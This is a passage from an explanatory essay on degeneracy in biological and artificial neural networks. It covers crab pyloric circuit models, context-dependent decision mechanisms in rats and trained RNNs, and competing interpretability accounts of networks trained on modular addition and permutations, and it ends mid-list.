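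The lobster ranges are fairly loose, allowing periods from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and collected the circuits that differed from each by less than 10% on all 15 features. The three groups had 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied over their full range. The pacemaker varied less, because its burst period largely sets the circuit's period. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar spread in much simpler model neurons. In a set of circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

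Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures or processes lead to the same result. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) gives the genetic code as the classic example, because several codons can specify the same amino acid.

Individual conductances still matter despite degeneracy, since nearly 98% of the simulated circuits failed the stricter test. Prinz and colleagues also show five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons. One has a normal firing order, another has LP and PY reversed, and in a third PY bursts only on every second cycle. The effect of a synapse therefore depends on the cells it connects, and changing one conductance preserves the rhythm only if the others are compatible with the new value.

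It is less clear how much these parameters vary in real animals. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich dispute the inference from the simulations to real circuits and question whether a database of models is adequate to settle the matter. Measurements do show substantial variation, which Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, puts at two- to sixfold for many of the important parameters. That is far less than in the simulations, where the nonzero strengths of a synapse differ by a factor of at least 33. Real circuits must also work under many neuromodulators, substances that alter the properties of neurons and synapses, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out some of their solutions.

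### Heating the pacemaker

If animals differ in their conductances, changing the temperature might reveal it. Temperature affects every channel, and the crab *Cancer borealis* naturally experiences daily swings between about 8 and 24°C. For *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker in ganglia from 14 crabs by blocking the synapses through which other neurons act on it. They heated each preparation from 11 to 31°C in steps of 4°C.

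Between 11 and 19°C, the average burst frequency rose steadily and the variation between animals did not change significantly. Above 19°C, the animals diverged, with three pacemakers speeding up as the temperature rose to 31°C, four levelling off or slowing down, and seven no longer oscillating. In some of the seven, the oscillations shrank gradually until they stopped, while in others they stopped abruptly at full size. The fraction of each cycle that the pacemaker spent bursting stayed nearly constant until the rhythm failed, so it would not have predicted the failure.

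To see how similar pacemakers could come apart like this, Rinberg and colleagues built a simple model with one inward, one outward and one leak current. Each temperature-sensitive quantity r follows

r(T) = r(11°C) × Q₁₀^((T − 11)/10),

so Q₁₀ is the factor by which it grows for every 10°C. If every quantity had the same Q₁₀, all the terms in the equations would grow together. The oscillation would speed up without changing shape, and it would never stop. Real channels differ, however. In the final model, the conductances have a Q₁₀ of 1.5 or 1.6, while the rate at which the outward current responds to voltage has a Q₁₀ of 3. Heating from 11 to 31°C multiplies a conductance with a Q₁₀ of 1.5 by 2.25, but it multiplies that rate by 9. The balance between the currents shifts, and whether the oscillation survives depends on where the balance began. Rinberg and colleagues varied the three conductances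 at random by up to 7.5% to produce 15 models. Near 11°C they behaved alike, but they diverged widely on heating.

This shows that small differences in conductance could explain the results, but nobody measured the conductances of the 14 pacemakers. The temperatures at which the crabs had been living may also have contributed, since Rinberg and colleagues kept their animals in tanks at roughly 7, 11 or 19°C. The review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs that spent three to four weeks in warm water. Their rhythm responded to moderate temperatures much as before, but stopped only at a higher temperature. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012, a circuit from a wild crab had an entirely normal frequency at low temperatures and kept its rhythm until 36–37°C, higher than the reviewers had ever seen. A recording made only at low temperature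 would not have shown that the warm water had changed the circuit.

### The same ablation at two temperatures

A circuit can also keep its rhythm as it warms while the currents that produce it change. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models of the whole pyloric circuit. They searched for conductances that gave a normal rhythm at 10°C, then for Q₁₀ values that preserved it up to 25°C. The models therefore match over this range by design. Above 25°C they failed in various ways, some falling silent and others firing irregularly.

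Alonso and Marder then removed one current at a time at both ends of the range where the rhythm is normal. The table gives their results for two potassium currents, the brief A current and the KCa current, which depends on calcium inside the cell.

| Current removed | Result at 10°C | Result at 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| A current, in one model | Irregular activity | Nearly normal rhythm, with irregular PY bursts |
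| KCa current, in another model | Slower rhythm in the normal order | Silence |

An experimenter who removed KCa at 10°C would conclude that the rhythm doesn't need it, but the rhythm does need it at 25°C. In one model, Alonso and Marder found that as the temperature rises, the A current supplies a shrinking share of the outward current just after a pacemaker burst, and KCa supplies a growing share. This change is smooth, so it can't be detected from the rhythm. For most types of current, removing the current completely had qualitatively different effects at the two temperatures in about half of the 36 models.

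An ablation can also have different effects in different animals at the same temperature. Bernard imagines blocking KCa in several animals and averaging the effect on their oscillations. If the current matters in some animals and not in others, the average may describe none of them. He compares this to averaging the answers of an imprecise machine that returns either square root of 4. Answers near 2 and −2 average to about 0, which is not a square root of 4.

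Some regularities hold across degenerate circuits. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) produced 100 pyloric models with similar rhythms and widely varying conductances. They randomly changed either all 27 intrinsic or all 7 synaptic conductances and counted how often the rhythm survived. The models differed in sensitivity, but all 100 tolerated the synaptic changes better. This may be partly because fewer synaptic conductances were changed. But in one example where they varied only two conductances at a time, the rhythm still survived over more of the tested range for synaptic pairs (62–94%) than for intrinsic pairs (49–58%).

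A circuit's responses to perturbation can even provide information about conductances that nobody has measured. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, simulated 7,690 circuits of two neurons that inhibit each other and fire half a cycle apart. They raised and lowered each intrinsic conductance in 15 steps and measured how far the timing between the two cells shifted. Certain combinations of conductances predicted the response to a given perturbation even when the rest were unknown, so the response tells us something about those combinations. This inference requires the equations that govern the whole family of circuits, which biologists do not fully know for the crab.

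### Different settings, matching responses

Different conductances can produce the same response. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) modeled a single neuron, unrelated to the pyloric circuit, in a bath of potassium, which rises outside cells during intense activity and epileptic seizures. They tried 500 combinations of sodium, potassium and chloride conductances at 20 potassium levels and classified the resulting activity by how bursts of spikes begin and end.

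They followed nine of these combinations as potassium rose. Four passed through the same patterns of activity in the same order, and so did a separate pair, although at different potassium levels. Two others matched at low potassium and then diverged. The matches are fairly coarse, because two neurons can start and end their bursts in the same way and still fire at different rates.

In another comparison, which of three parameter sets behaved alike depended on the potassium level. At low potassium, the first and second responded similarly to a pulse of current, while the third responded differently. At high potassium, the second and third produced the same type of burst, while the first produced another. Neurons with different parameters can therefore behave alike in one condition and differently in another, so matching activity in one condition does not establish that two neurons have matching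 parameters or will behave alike in other conditions.

### How trained networks differ

Researchers can read every weight of an artificial network from a file, copy the network and test each copy in a different way, but they can't do any of this with the crab's ganglion. Alonso and Marder note that it is hard to measure one current without blocking the others, and that blocking them changes the activity under study. The parameters may also change over time, since neurons continually replace their channels.

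The pyloric models match each other only within a tolerance, whereas two-layer networks with different weights can match exactly. Prinz and colleagues tested a fixed grid of settings instead of training their circuits, so their 2.2% figure is not an estimate of how often trained networks reach the same behaviour in different ways.

Knowing every parameter of a circuit is not enough to explain its behaviour, however. Prinz and colleagues knew every conductance in their models, and the synapses made some circuits easy to understand. For instance, PY fired before LP in circuits where LP received its inhibition mainly through a slow synapse and PY through a fast one. But for many other circuits, they found no obvious explanation in the properties of the cells and synapses.

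## Choosing by context in rats, monkeys and trained networks

The crab's pyloric circuit produces one rhythm, but many circuits have to respond to the same input differently depending on the task. Networks can therefore also differ in how context affects them. Context might change the signals that reach a circuit or how the circuit processes them, and the animal's choices can be the same in both cases.

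In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a task of this kind. In each trial, a rat heard a 1.3-second train of short sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right speaker and had a low or high frequency. A cue before the train indicated which feature mattered. In the location context, the rat had to turn toward the side that played more pulses. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. A train of mostly high pulses from the left speaker therefore called for a left turn in the location context and a right turn in the frequency context. The contexts alternated in blocks of at least 30 trials, and trained rats switched within four trials of a new block.

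The task follows an earlier monkey task that used the motion and colour of a visual display (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*). In both tasks, the animal must add up the evidence about one feature over time and leave out evidence about the other.

### How a pulse moves a decision

Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. The firing rates of N neurons at one moment define a point in an N-dimensional space. While a rat listened, the part of the activity that predicted its choice moved along a nearly straight line, called the choice axis, in one direction before right turns and in the other before left turns. Neuroscientists commonly read the position on this axis as the evidence accumulated so far.

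An accumulator has to hold its value between pulses, so the activity should be stable at every point on the axis. A line of such stable points is a line attractor. Near the line, the dynamics are approximately

dr/dt = Mr,

where r is the deviation of the activity from a point on the line. The matrix M has one eigenvalue of zero, whose right eigenvector ρ points along the line. All its other eigenvalues have negative real parts, so activity off the line decays.

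The zero eigenvalue also has a left eigenvector s, which satisfies sᵀM = 0 and which we can scale so that s·ρ = 1. Suppose a pulse pushes the activity from the starting point on the line to r = i, where i is the pulse's input vector. The quantity s·r then stays at its initial value s·i, because its rate of change is sᵀMr = 0. When the rest of the response has decayed, the activity is back on the line at some point r = cρ, where s·r = c. The pulse has therefore moved the decision by

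c = s·i.

The vector s is called the selection vector because it determines which part of an input has a lasting effect.

For example, three neurons could have the choice axis (1, 0, 0) and the dynamics dr₁/dt = r₂, dr₂/dt = −r₂ and dr₃/dt = −r₃, with time measured in units of the decay time. Their selection vector is then (1, 1, 0). A pulse with input vector (0, 1, 1) does not immediately change activity along the choice axis. But as the second neuron's activity decays, it drives the first neuron, whose activity rises as 1 − e^(−t) toward 1. The third neuron's activity decays without affecting the decision.

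### Three ways for context to act

To solve the task, a network needs s·i to be larger when a feature is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I). The difference is

Δ(s·i) = s_R·i_R − s_I·i_I.

Let s̄ and ī be the averages over the two contexts, and let Δs and Δi be the differences, relevant minus irrelevant. Then s_R = s̄ + Δs/2 and s_I = s̄ − Δs/2, and the same holds for i. Multiplying out, the terms s̄·ī and Δs·Δi/4 cancel, which leaves

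Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

Pagan and colleagues then split Δi into a part parallel to the choice axis, Δi∥, and a part orthogonal to it, Δi⊥. This gives three components:

- Direct input modulation, s̄·Δi∥: context changes how far the pulse itself pushes the activity along the choice axis.
- Indirect input modulation, s̄·Δi⊥: context changes the input in other directions, and the dynamics then carry the difference onto the axis.
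- Selection vector modulation, Δs·ī: context changes the dynamics, so that the same push has a different lasting effect.

Three small networks, all with the choice axis (1, 0, 0), show each component on its own. The arrows point from the relevant context to the irrelevant one.

| Network | Selection vector s | Input vector i | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) in both | (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1) | Indirect input modulation |
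| B | (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) in both | Selection vector modulation |
| C | (1, 0, 0) in both | (1, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1) | Direct input modulation |

In all three networks, s·i is 1 when the input is relevant and 0 when it is not, so the networks make the same decisions. An irrelevant input still activates the third neuron in every network, and also the second neuron in network B, so it can be detected in the activity of all three.

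Selection vector modulation requires context to change the dynamics of the decision-making region itself. Input modulation could arise elsewhere in the brain, for instance in a sensory area or in the pathway from it.

Because the components add up to the total, Pagan and colleagues express them as percentages and plot each network as a point in a triangle, with one pure solution at each corner. The percentages don't always predict what an intervention would do. Suppose s changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and i changes from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1). The formula assigns half of the difference to each change. Either change alone is enough to cancel the irrelevant input, so reversing just one of them wouldn't change the decisions.

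### Why selection vector modulation looked like the answer

Mante and colleagues had two reasons to favour selection vector modulation. The first came from the monkeys' average neural activity. The researchers grouped trials by the strength of the evidence and plotted how this average moved through the space of firing rates. The paths for different strengths stayed apart even when the evidence was irrelevant, which showed that it still reached the frontal cortex. Pagan and colleagues found the same in their rats.

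This finding counts against the strictest form of early gating, in which irrelevant input never arrives. It does not count against input modulation in general, because networks A and C change the input and still leave the irrelevant feature visible. The strength of the irrelevant signal is also not a reliable sign of the mechanism. With s = (1, 1, 0), the input (0, 1, 0) moves the decision by 1, while (0, 0, 3), three times as long, has no lasting effect. Pagan and colleagues make this point against studies that infer early gating from a weaker signal in the irrelevant context.

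The second reason came from artificial networks. Mante and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to perform the monkeys' task. The networks' averaged paths resembled the monkeys', and an analysis of the networks' linearised dynamics found selection vector modulation. But *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method could not have found anything else.

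Each unit has a net input x and an output r = g(x), where g is a nonlinear function. Let W be the recurrent weights and u the external input from a pulse. Near a fixed point, we can describe small changes from one time step to the next in terms of either quantity:

net inputs: x(k+1) = WD x(k) + u

outputs: r(k+1) = DW r(k) + D u.

The diagonal matrix D holds each unit's gain, the change in its output for a small change in its net input. A constant context signal shifts the fixed point, which changes the gains, so D depends on context even though W and u do not.

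Mante and colleagues used the description in terms of net inputs. In that description the input vector is u in both contexts, so Δi is zero by construction and every effect of context counts as selection vector modulation. In terms of outputs, the input vector is Du, which can change. The two descriptions produce the same trajectories, and their selection vectors are related by s_x = D s_r, so the effect of a pulse is also the same:

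s_x·u = s_r·(Du).

Suppose, for instance, that one unit's gain is 1 in the relevant context and close to 0 in the irrelevant one, while its entry in s_r stays at 1. The input shrinks and the selection vector stays the same if we describe the network by its units' outputs, but the reverse is true if we describe it by their net inputs. The split between the two mechanisms therefore depends on which variables we use. Outputs are the natural choice for comparing the network with recordings, because they correspond roughly to firing rates. Even then, input modulation in such a network need not come from outside it, since changes in its own units' gains produce the effect.

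### Trained and engineered networks

Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis in terms of outputs. They trained 1,000 networks of 100 units each from different random starting weights, and all learned the task with high accuracy. Most lay near the corner for selection vector modulation. This evidence alone would seem to support the original conclusion.

Pagan and colleagues then built new networks by keeping a trained network's recurrent weights and context signals and choosing new weights for the incoming evidence themselves, without training. The fixed points are calculated for the silences between pulses, so new evidence weights do not change them, the gains or the selection vectors. Each of the three components is then a weighted sum of the evidence weights. To build a network with only direct input modulation, for example, they chose evidence weights that made this component large,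 set the other two to zero, and gave irrelevant pulses no lasting effect.

Networks built from the same trained network can thus lie at opposite corners of the triangle even though they share their recurrent weights. The selection vector changes with context in all of them, but in some the evidence enters along directions where this change has no effect. A change in the dynamics therefore establishes selection vector modulation only if the resulting change in the selection vector lines up with the input vector. Likewise, a change in the input establishes input modulation only if it lines up with the selection vector.

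Engineered networks from across the triangle performed the task, and their averaged paths qualitatively resembled those of the rats and monkeys. A calculation with networks A, B and C suggests why averages are so uninformative. If relevant evidence arrives steadily at one unit per decay time, network C's position on the choice axis after time t is t. For networks A and B it is t − 1 + e^(−t), because each contribution takes time to reach the axis. With a decay time of 100 milliseconds, the value Pagan and colleagues used to analyse their networks, a 1.3-second train takes network C to 13 and networks A and B to 12. The paths differ mainly by a short lag, which is easy to miss in an average over trials.

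Other published models of the task are also spread over the triangle. Pagan and colleagues place one at the corner for indirect input modulation and another halfway between direct input modulation and selection vector modulation. The comparison assumes that the choice axis points the same way in both contexts. In the rats, the angle between the axes for the two contexts averaged 1.6° and differed significantly from zero in only one of the seven rats. But a study of monkey parietal cortex found that the axis rotated between contexts. When the axis rotates, the difference between contexts has four components instead of three.

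### Responses to single pulses

The lag is much easier to see in the response to a single pulse. In network C, the relevant and irrelevant responses differ on the choice axis as soon as the pulse arrives, and the difference stays at 1. In networks A and B, the difference starts at zero and grows as 1 − e^(−t).

Pagan and colleagues could make this measurement because they knew the exact time of every pulse in the rats' task. They used regression to estimate how each neuron responded to a pulse over the following 0.65 seconds, and projected the population's response onto the choice axis. They then subtracted the response when the pulse was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant, fitted a straight line to the difference, and used the line's slope as a summary. A flat line suggests direct input modulation, and a rising line suggests either of the other two components. In engineered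 networks, the slope fell steadily as the share of direct input modulation rose.

The slopes varied widely among the seven rats. They also varied within individual rats, and a rat's slope for location did not appear to predict its slope for frequency. This fits the theory, in which a network can handle each feature differently. All seven rats performed the task well, but an average over them would have described a mixture that few of them may have used.

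Some of the variation might come from the recordings. The number of neurons per rat ranged from 54 to 2,047. In five rats the electrodes were in the frontal orienting fields, a region involved in choosing where to turn, and in the other two they were in the medial prefrontal cortex. Pagan and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the two regions encoded the task. They could also check more directly whether the slopes reflected something real, because the theory predicts that the slopes are related to the rats' behaviour.

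### Linking the slopes to choices

Suppose the rat commits to a choice at time T, according to its position on the choice axis. In network C, context makes the same difference to the effect of every pulse, whenever it arrives. In networks A and B, the difference for a pulse at time t is 1 − e^(−(T−t)), with time measured in units of the decay time, because the pulse has only T − t to take effect. Context therefore hardly changes the effect of late pulses. With a decay time of 100 milliseconds, the difference is 0.99 for a pulse 500 milliseconds before the choice, 0.63 for one 100 milliseconds before it, and 0.10 for one 10 milliseconds before it.

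Pagan and colleagues estimated how heavily the rats weighted the evidence in each 50-millisecond interval when choosing, and subtracted the weights in the irrelevant context from those in the relevant one. If the theory is right, this difference, plotted over time, should be the mirror image in time of the difference in neural response. A rat whose neural difference rises steeply after each pulse should show a behavioural difference that falls steeply toward the end of the pulse train.

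The two slopes had a correlation of −0.73 (P < 0.01). The neural slopes came from pulses in the first half of the train and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half, so noise in a shared set of pulses cannot explain the result. Random error in either measure would normally weaken such a correlation. However, the sample has only 14 points from seven rats, and the two points from each rat are not fully independent. For each feature alone, the correlation was −0.71, but the evidence was weaker with only seven points (P < 0.1). A correlation of −0.73 also leaves almost half of the variance unexplained.

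The result supports the idea that position on the choice axis drives the rats' choices and that the rats differ in how quickly context affects that position. It goes further than a match between recordings because it links a difference in neural activity to a difference in behaviour that the theory predicted.

### What the pulse responses cannot separate

The slope does not separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation. Networks A and B have identical responses on the choice axis in both contexts, so they predict the same behaviour. For a rat with a rising slope, we therefore don't know whether context changed the input or the dynamics, which was the question Mante and colleagues set out to answer.

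Networks A and B differ off the axis, because an irrelevant pulse activates the second neuron only in B. But in a real brain, nobody knows in advance which direction to examine. Pagan and colleagues would need to estimate the selection vector in each context, which they suggest might be possible by recording from many more neurons at once and using newer methods for inferring dynamics.

The neural analysis is also limited by its 20-millisecond resolution. If the dynamics carried a difference onto the choice axis faster than that, the difference would seem immediate, and a change in the dynamics could be mistaken for direct input modulation. The slopes varied smoothly from rat to rat, which Pagan and colleagues take as a sign that the dynamics were slow enough to detect in most of them.

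Recordings from monkeys leave the same ambiguity. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal activity from these recordings. Two kinds of model performed equally well. In one, context changed the recurrent dynamics, which briefly amplified the inputs. In the other, context made subtle changes to the inputs.

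### Clues from connectivity

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) show in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* that the rank of an artificial network's recurrent weights limits how context can act, and therefore which solutions the network can use.

The simplest case is a recurrent weight matrix of rank one, W = mnᵀ/N, where N is the number of units. Such a network computes a single weighted sum of its activity, with weights n, and feeds the result back along the direction m. In terms of outputs, the linearised dynamics are M = −I + Dmnᵀ/N, with time in units of the decay time. Multiplying from the left by nᵀ gives

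nᵀM = (nᵀDm/N − 1)nᵀ.

So n is a left eigenvector whatever the gains are, and on a line attractor its eigenvalue is zero. The selection vector therefore points along n in every context, so the network can only use input modulation. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks, which solved the task this way and still showed the irrelevant feature in their averaged activity. In terms of net inputs, the selection vector of the same networks would be Dn, which changes with context. The analysis that Mante and colleagues used would therefore have classified them as using selection vector modulation.

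Selection vector modulation needs at least one additional step between the evidence and the decision. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network in which each feature first drives an intermediate signal, which then drives the decision. If E stands for the strength of each link, the total effect of a pulse in a network with both a direct and an intermediate route is

E(input→decision) + E(input→intermediate) × E(intermediate→decision).

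Context can change the links from the input (input modulation) or the link from the intermediate signal to the decision (selection vector modulation). Zhang and colleagues prove that, for networks of this form, this definition agrees with the one based on s and i.

Networks with more intermediate steps have more links where selection vector modulation can occur, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to be more common in networks whose weights have a higher effective rank. They trained networks without a rank limit, 100 at each of 20 strengths of a penalty on squared weights. The share of selection vector modulation rose with effective rank, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Stronger penalties produced weights of lower rank, so the penalty influences which mechanism the networks learn. The 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained may therefore cluster near one corner because of the training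 method as well as the task.

### Proposed signatures in neural activity

The intermediate signal could be identified in recordings by its time course. After a pulse, the input signal decays as e^(−t), while the intermediate signal follows te^(−t), which rises, peaks after one decay time and then falls. Zhang and colleagues found units with this type of response in a trained network of high effective rank, but not in one of low effective rank. They also split the responses of all units into a persistent pattern and several transient ones. The share of transient variance not captured by the first transient pattern had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

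Zhang and colleagues warn that this index may fail in real brains. They added a second population of randomly connected units to some trained networks. These units did not influence the original population or the output, so the mechanism stayed the same, but the index was no longer reliable. The added units are much like the auxiliary units that can dominate a similarity matrix in two-layer networks. The index worked in the original networks because most of their activity served the task, and higher brain regions probably contain much activity that does not.

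Even without such extra activity, no index based on recordings alone can always identify the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks that use different mechanisms but have activity that matches neuron for neuron. Both contain two intermediate signals about the same feature. The first carries the feature in both contexts, and the second only when it is relevant. In one network, the decision depends on the second signal, which context has already filtered, so the mechanism is input modulation. In the other, the decision depends on the first signal through a link that is active only in the relevant context, so the mechanism is selection vector modulation. Their activity is identical because each network also produces the signal it does not use for this feature.

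Removing the filtered signal would distinguish the two networks, because it would stop the feature from influencing decisions in the first but not in the second. In an animal, this would mean altering one pattern of activity while leaving the others in the same neurons intact. Pagan and colleagues silenced the frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain in three rats, and the rats became less accurate. But silencing a whole region removes both signals, so it would impair either network.

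## Networks trained on modular addition and permutations: one pattern, several proposed algorithms

Researchers can run a small artificial network on every possible input, and can remove one pattern of activity while leaving the others intact. They have done both with networks trained on simple arithmetic, but still disagree about which algorithms the networks use.

The best-known task is modular addition, which means finding (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12. A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task with p = 59.

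Each network starts by converting the two numbers into embeddings, which are learned lists of values. It ends with a score, or logit, for each of the 59 possible answers, and the highest logit determines its answer. After training, the embeddings usually form circles. In a suitable plane, the number a sits at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. At k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, as on a clock face. At k = 17, consecutive numbers are 17/59 of the circle apart, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 (17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than 2 × 59). A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

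### Clock and Pizza

Two different algorithms can start from these circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two inputs:

1. Embed a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each candidate c, take the inner product of this position with (cos wc, sin wc). The result is the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c = (a + b) mod 59.

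Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the inputs and does not need to multiply them:

1. Embed a and b on the circle.
2. Average the two positions. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).
4. Take the inner product with (cos wc, sin wc). The logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

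All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling each point's angle makes the two slices coincide. Absolute values are enough for this step. For example, |cos θ| − |sin θ| matches cos 2θ at 0°, 45° and 90°, where both equal 1, 0 and −1. Two ReLUs can produce an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Researchers can read from the weights how a trained middle layer combines its ReLUs.

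The Pizza logit has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. At frequency 1, the inputs 40 and 11 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. They differ by 29, which makes the factor |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027. In the Clock, the correct answer, 51, has a logit of 1 and its neighbours, 50 and 52, have logits of 0.9943, so the correct answer leads by 0.0057. In the Pizza, the lead shrinks to 0.00015, and a little noise could reverse it.

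Additional circles can make up for this. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 10, the factors are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so the frequency-17 circle supplies most of the signal.

### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms start by placing the inputs on circles, so inspecting the embeddings cannot determine which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for quantities that differ between the algorithms. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention, which can multiply signals from the two inputs, to one with constant attention, which can only add them.

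One test, gradient symmetry, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings E_a and E_b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to E_a and E_b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the logit, and gradient symmetry should be close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing E_a depends on E_b.

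Another test checks whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. Its metric, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of these logits among inputs with the same difference, divided by their standard deviation across all inputs. A low value suggests the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to their three main circles and measured how accurate the network remained.

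| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's single-circle logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock.

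The ordinary-attention network matches the Clock less exactly. After the reduction to one circle, the logits of its correct answers varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect the last step is imperfect.

In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention varied. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others had embeddings that did not form circles. The same training data can therefore produce different algorithms, and the architecture influences which one a network learns.

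The Pizza network also had three extra circles that could have compensated for its weakness on nearly opposite inputs. Each had twice the frequency of a main circle, which places such inputs close together. However, the network reached only 16.7% accuracy with these three circles alone. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles formed early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. Like the auxiliary units in two-layer networks, they are visible in the activations but contribute little to the output.

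### One scheme behind both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a modular problem into smaller ones. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed number.

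This does not work directly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. The frequencies of the Pizza network give an example:

| Frequency | 10 and its two neighbours on the circle |
|---|---|
| 17 | 3, 10, 17 |
| 3 | 49, 10, 30 |
| 44 | 6, 10, 14 |

Only 10 appears in all three sets. Real units respond to a larger part of the circle, and the network adds their signals instead of intersecting sets, but the correct answer still scores highest because the signals from every circle support it.

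Surprisingly few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues model the logit of c as the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over m random frequencies. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, six frequencies give at least a 95% chance of a lead above 0.6. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way. An exception is the one-layer network without learned embeddings, which uses about n/2 frequencies.

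McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Clock and Pizza can likewise both be correct descriptions of how particular networks carry out one general scheme. But the general scheme does not specify how strongly each circle contributes for a given pair of inputs, so we need the Pizza description to predict that the constant-attention network fails on nearly opposite inputs when it has only one circle.

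Some comparisons also cannot show the difference. In one, McCracken and colleagues hold b at 5, renumber the inputs so that every unit has frequency 1, and find that units from the different networks respond to a in much the same way. But when b is fixed, multiplying by cos wb and adding it both leave a sinusoid in a, so the difference appears only when both a and b vary.

### Matrices or cosets?

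A dispute over a network trained on permutations shows how hard it can be to choose between two accounts of the same network. There are 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to output xy, the result of applying y first and then x.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. Their algorithm uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and gives each candidate z the logit

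tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

The network they studied most closely had 128 hidden ReLUs and used two representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix, which is a compressed form of a 5 × 5 table that has a 1 in row j, column i if the permutation moves item i to place j, and zeros elsewhere.

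Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence:

- The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which is one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.
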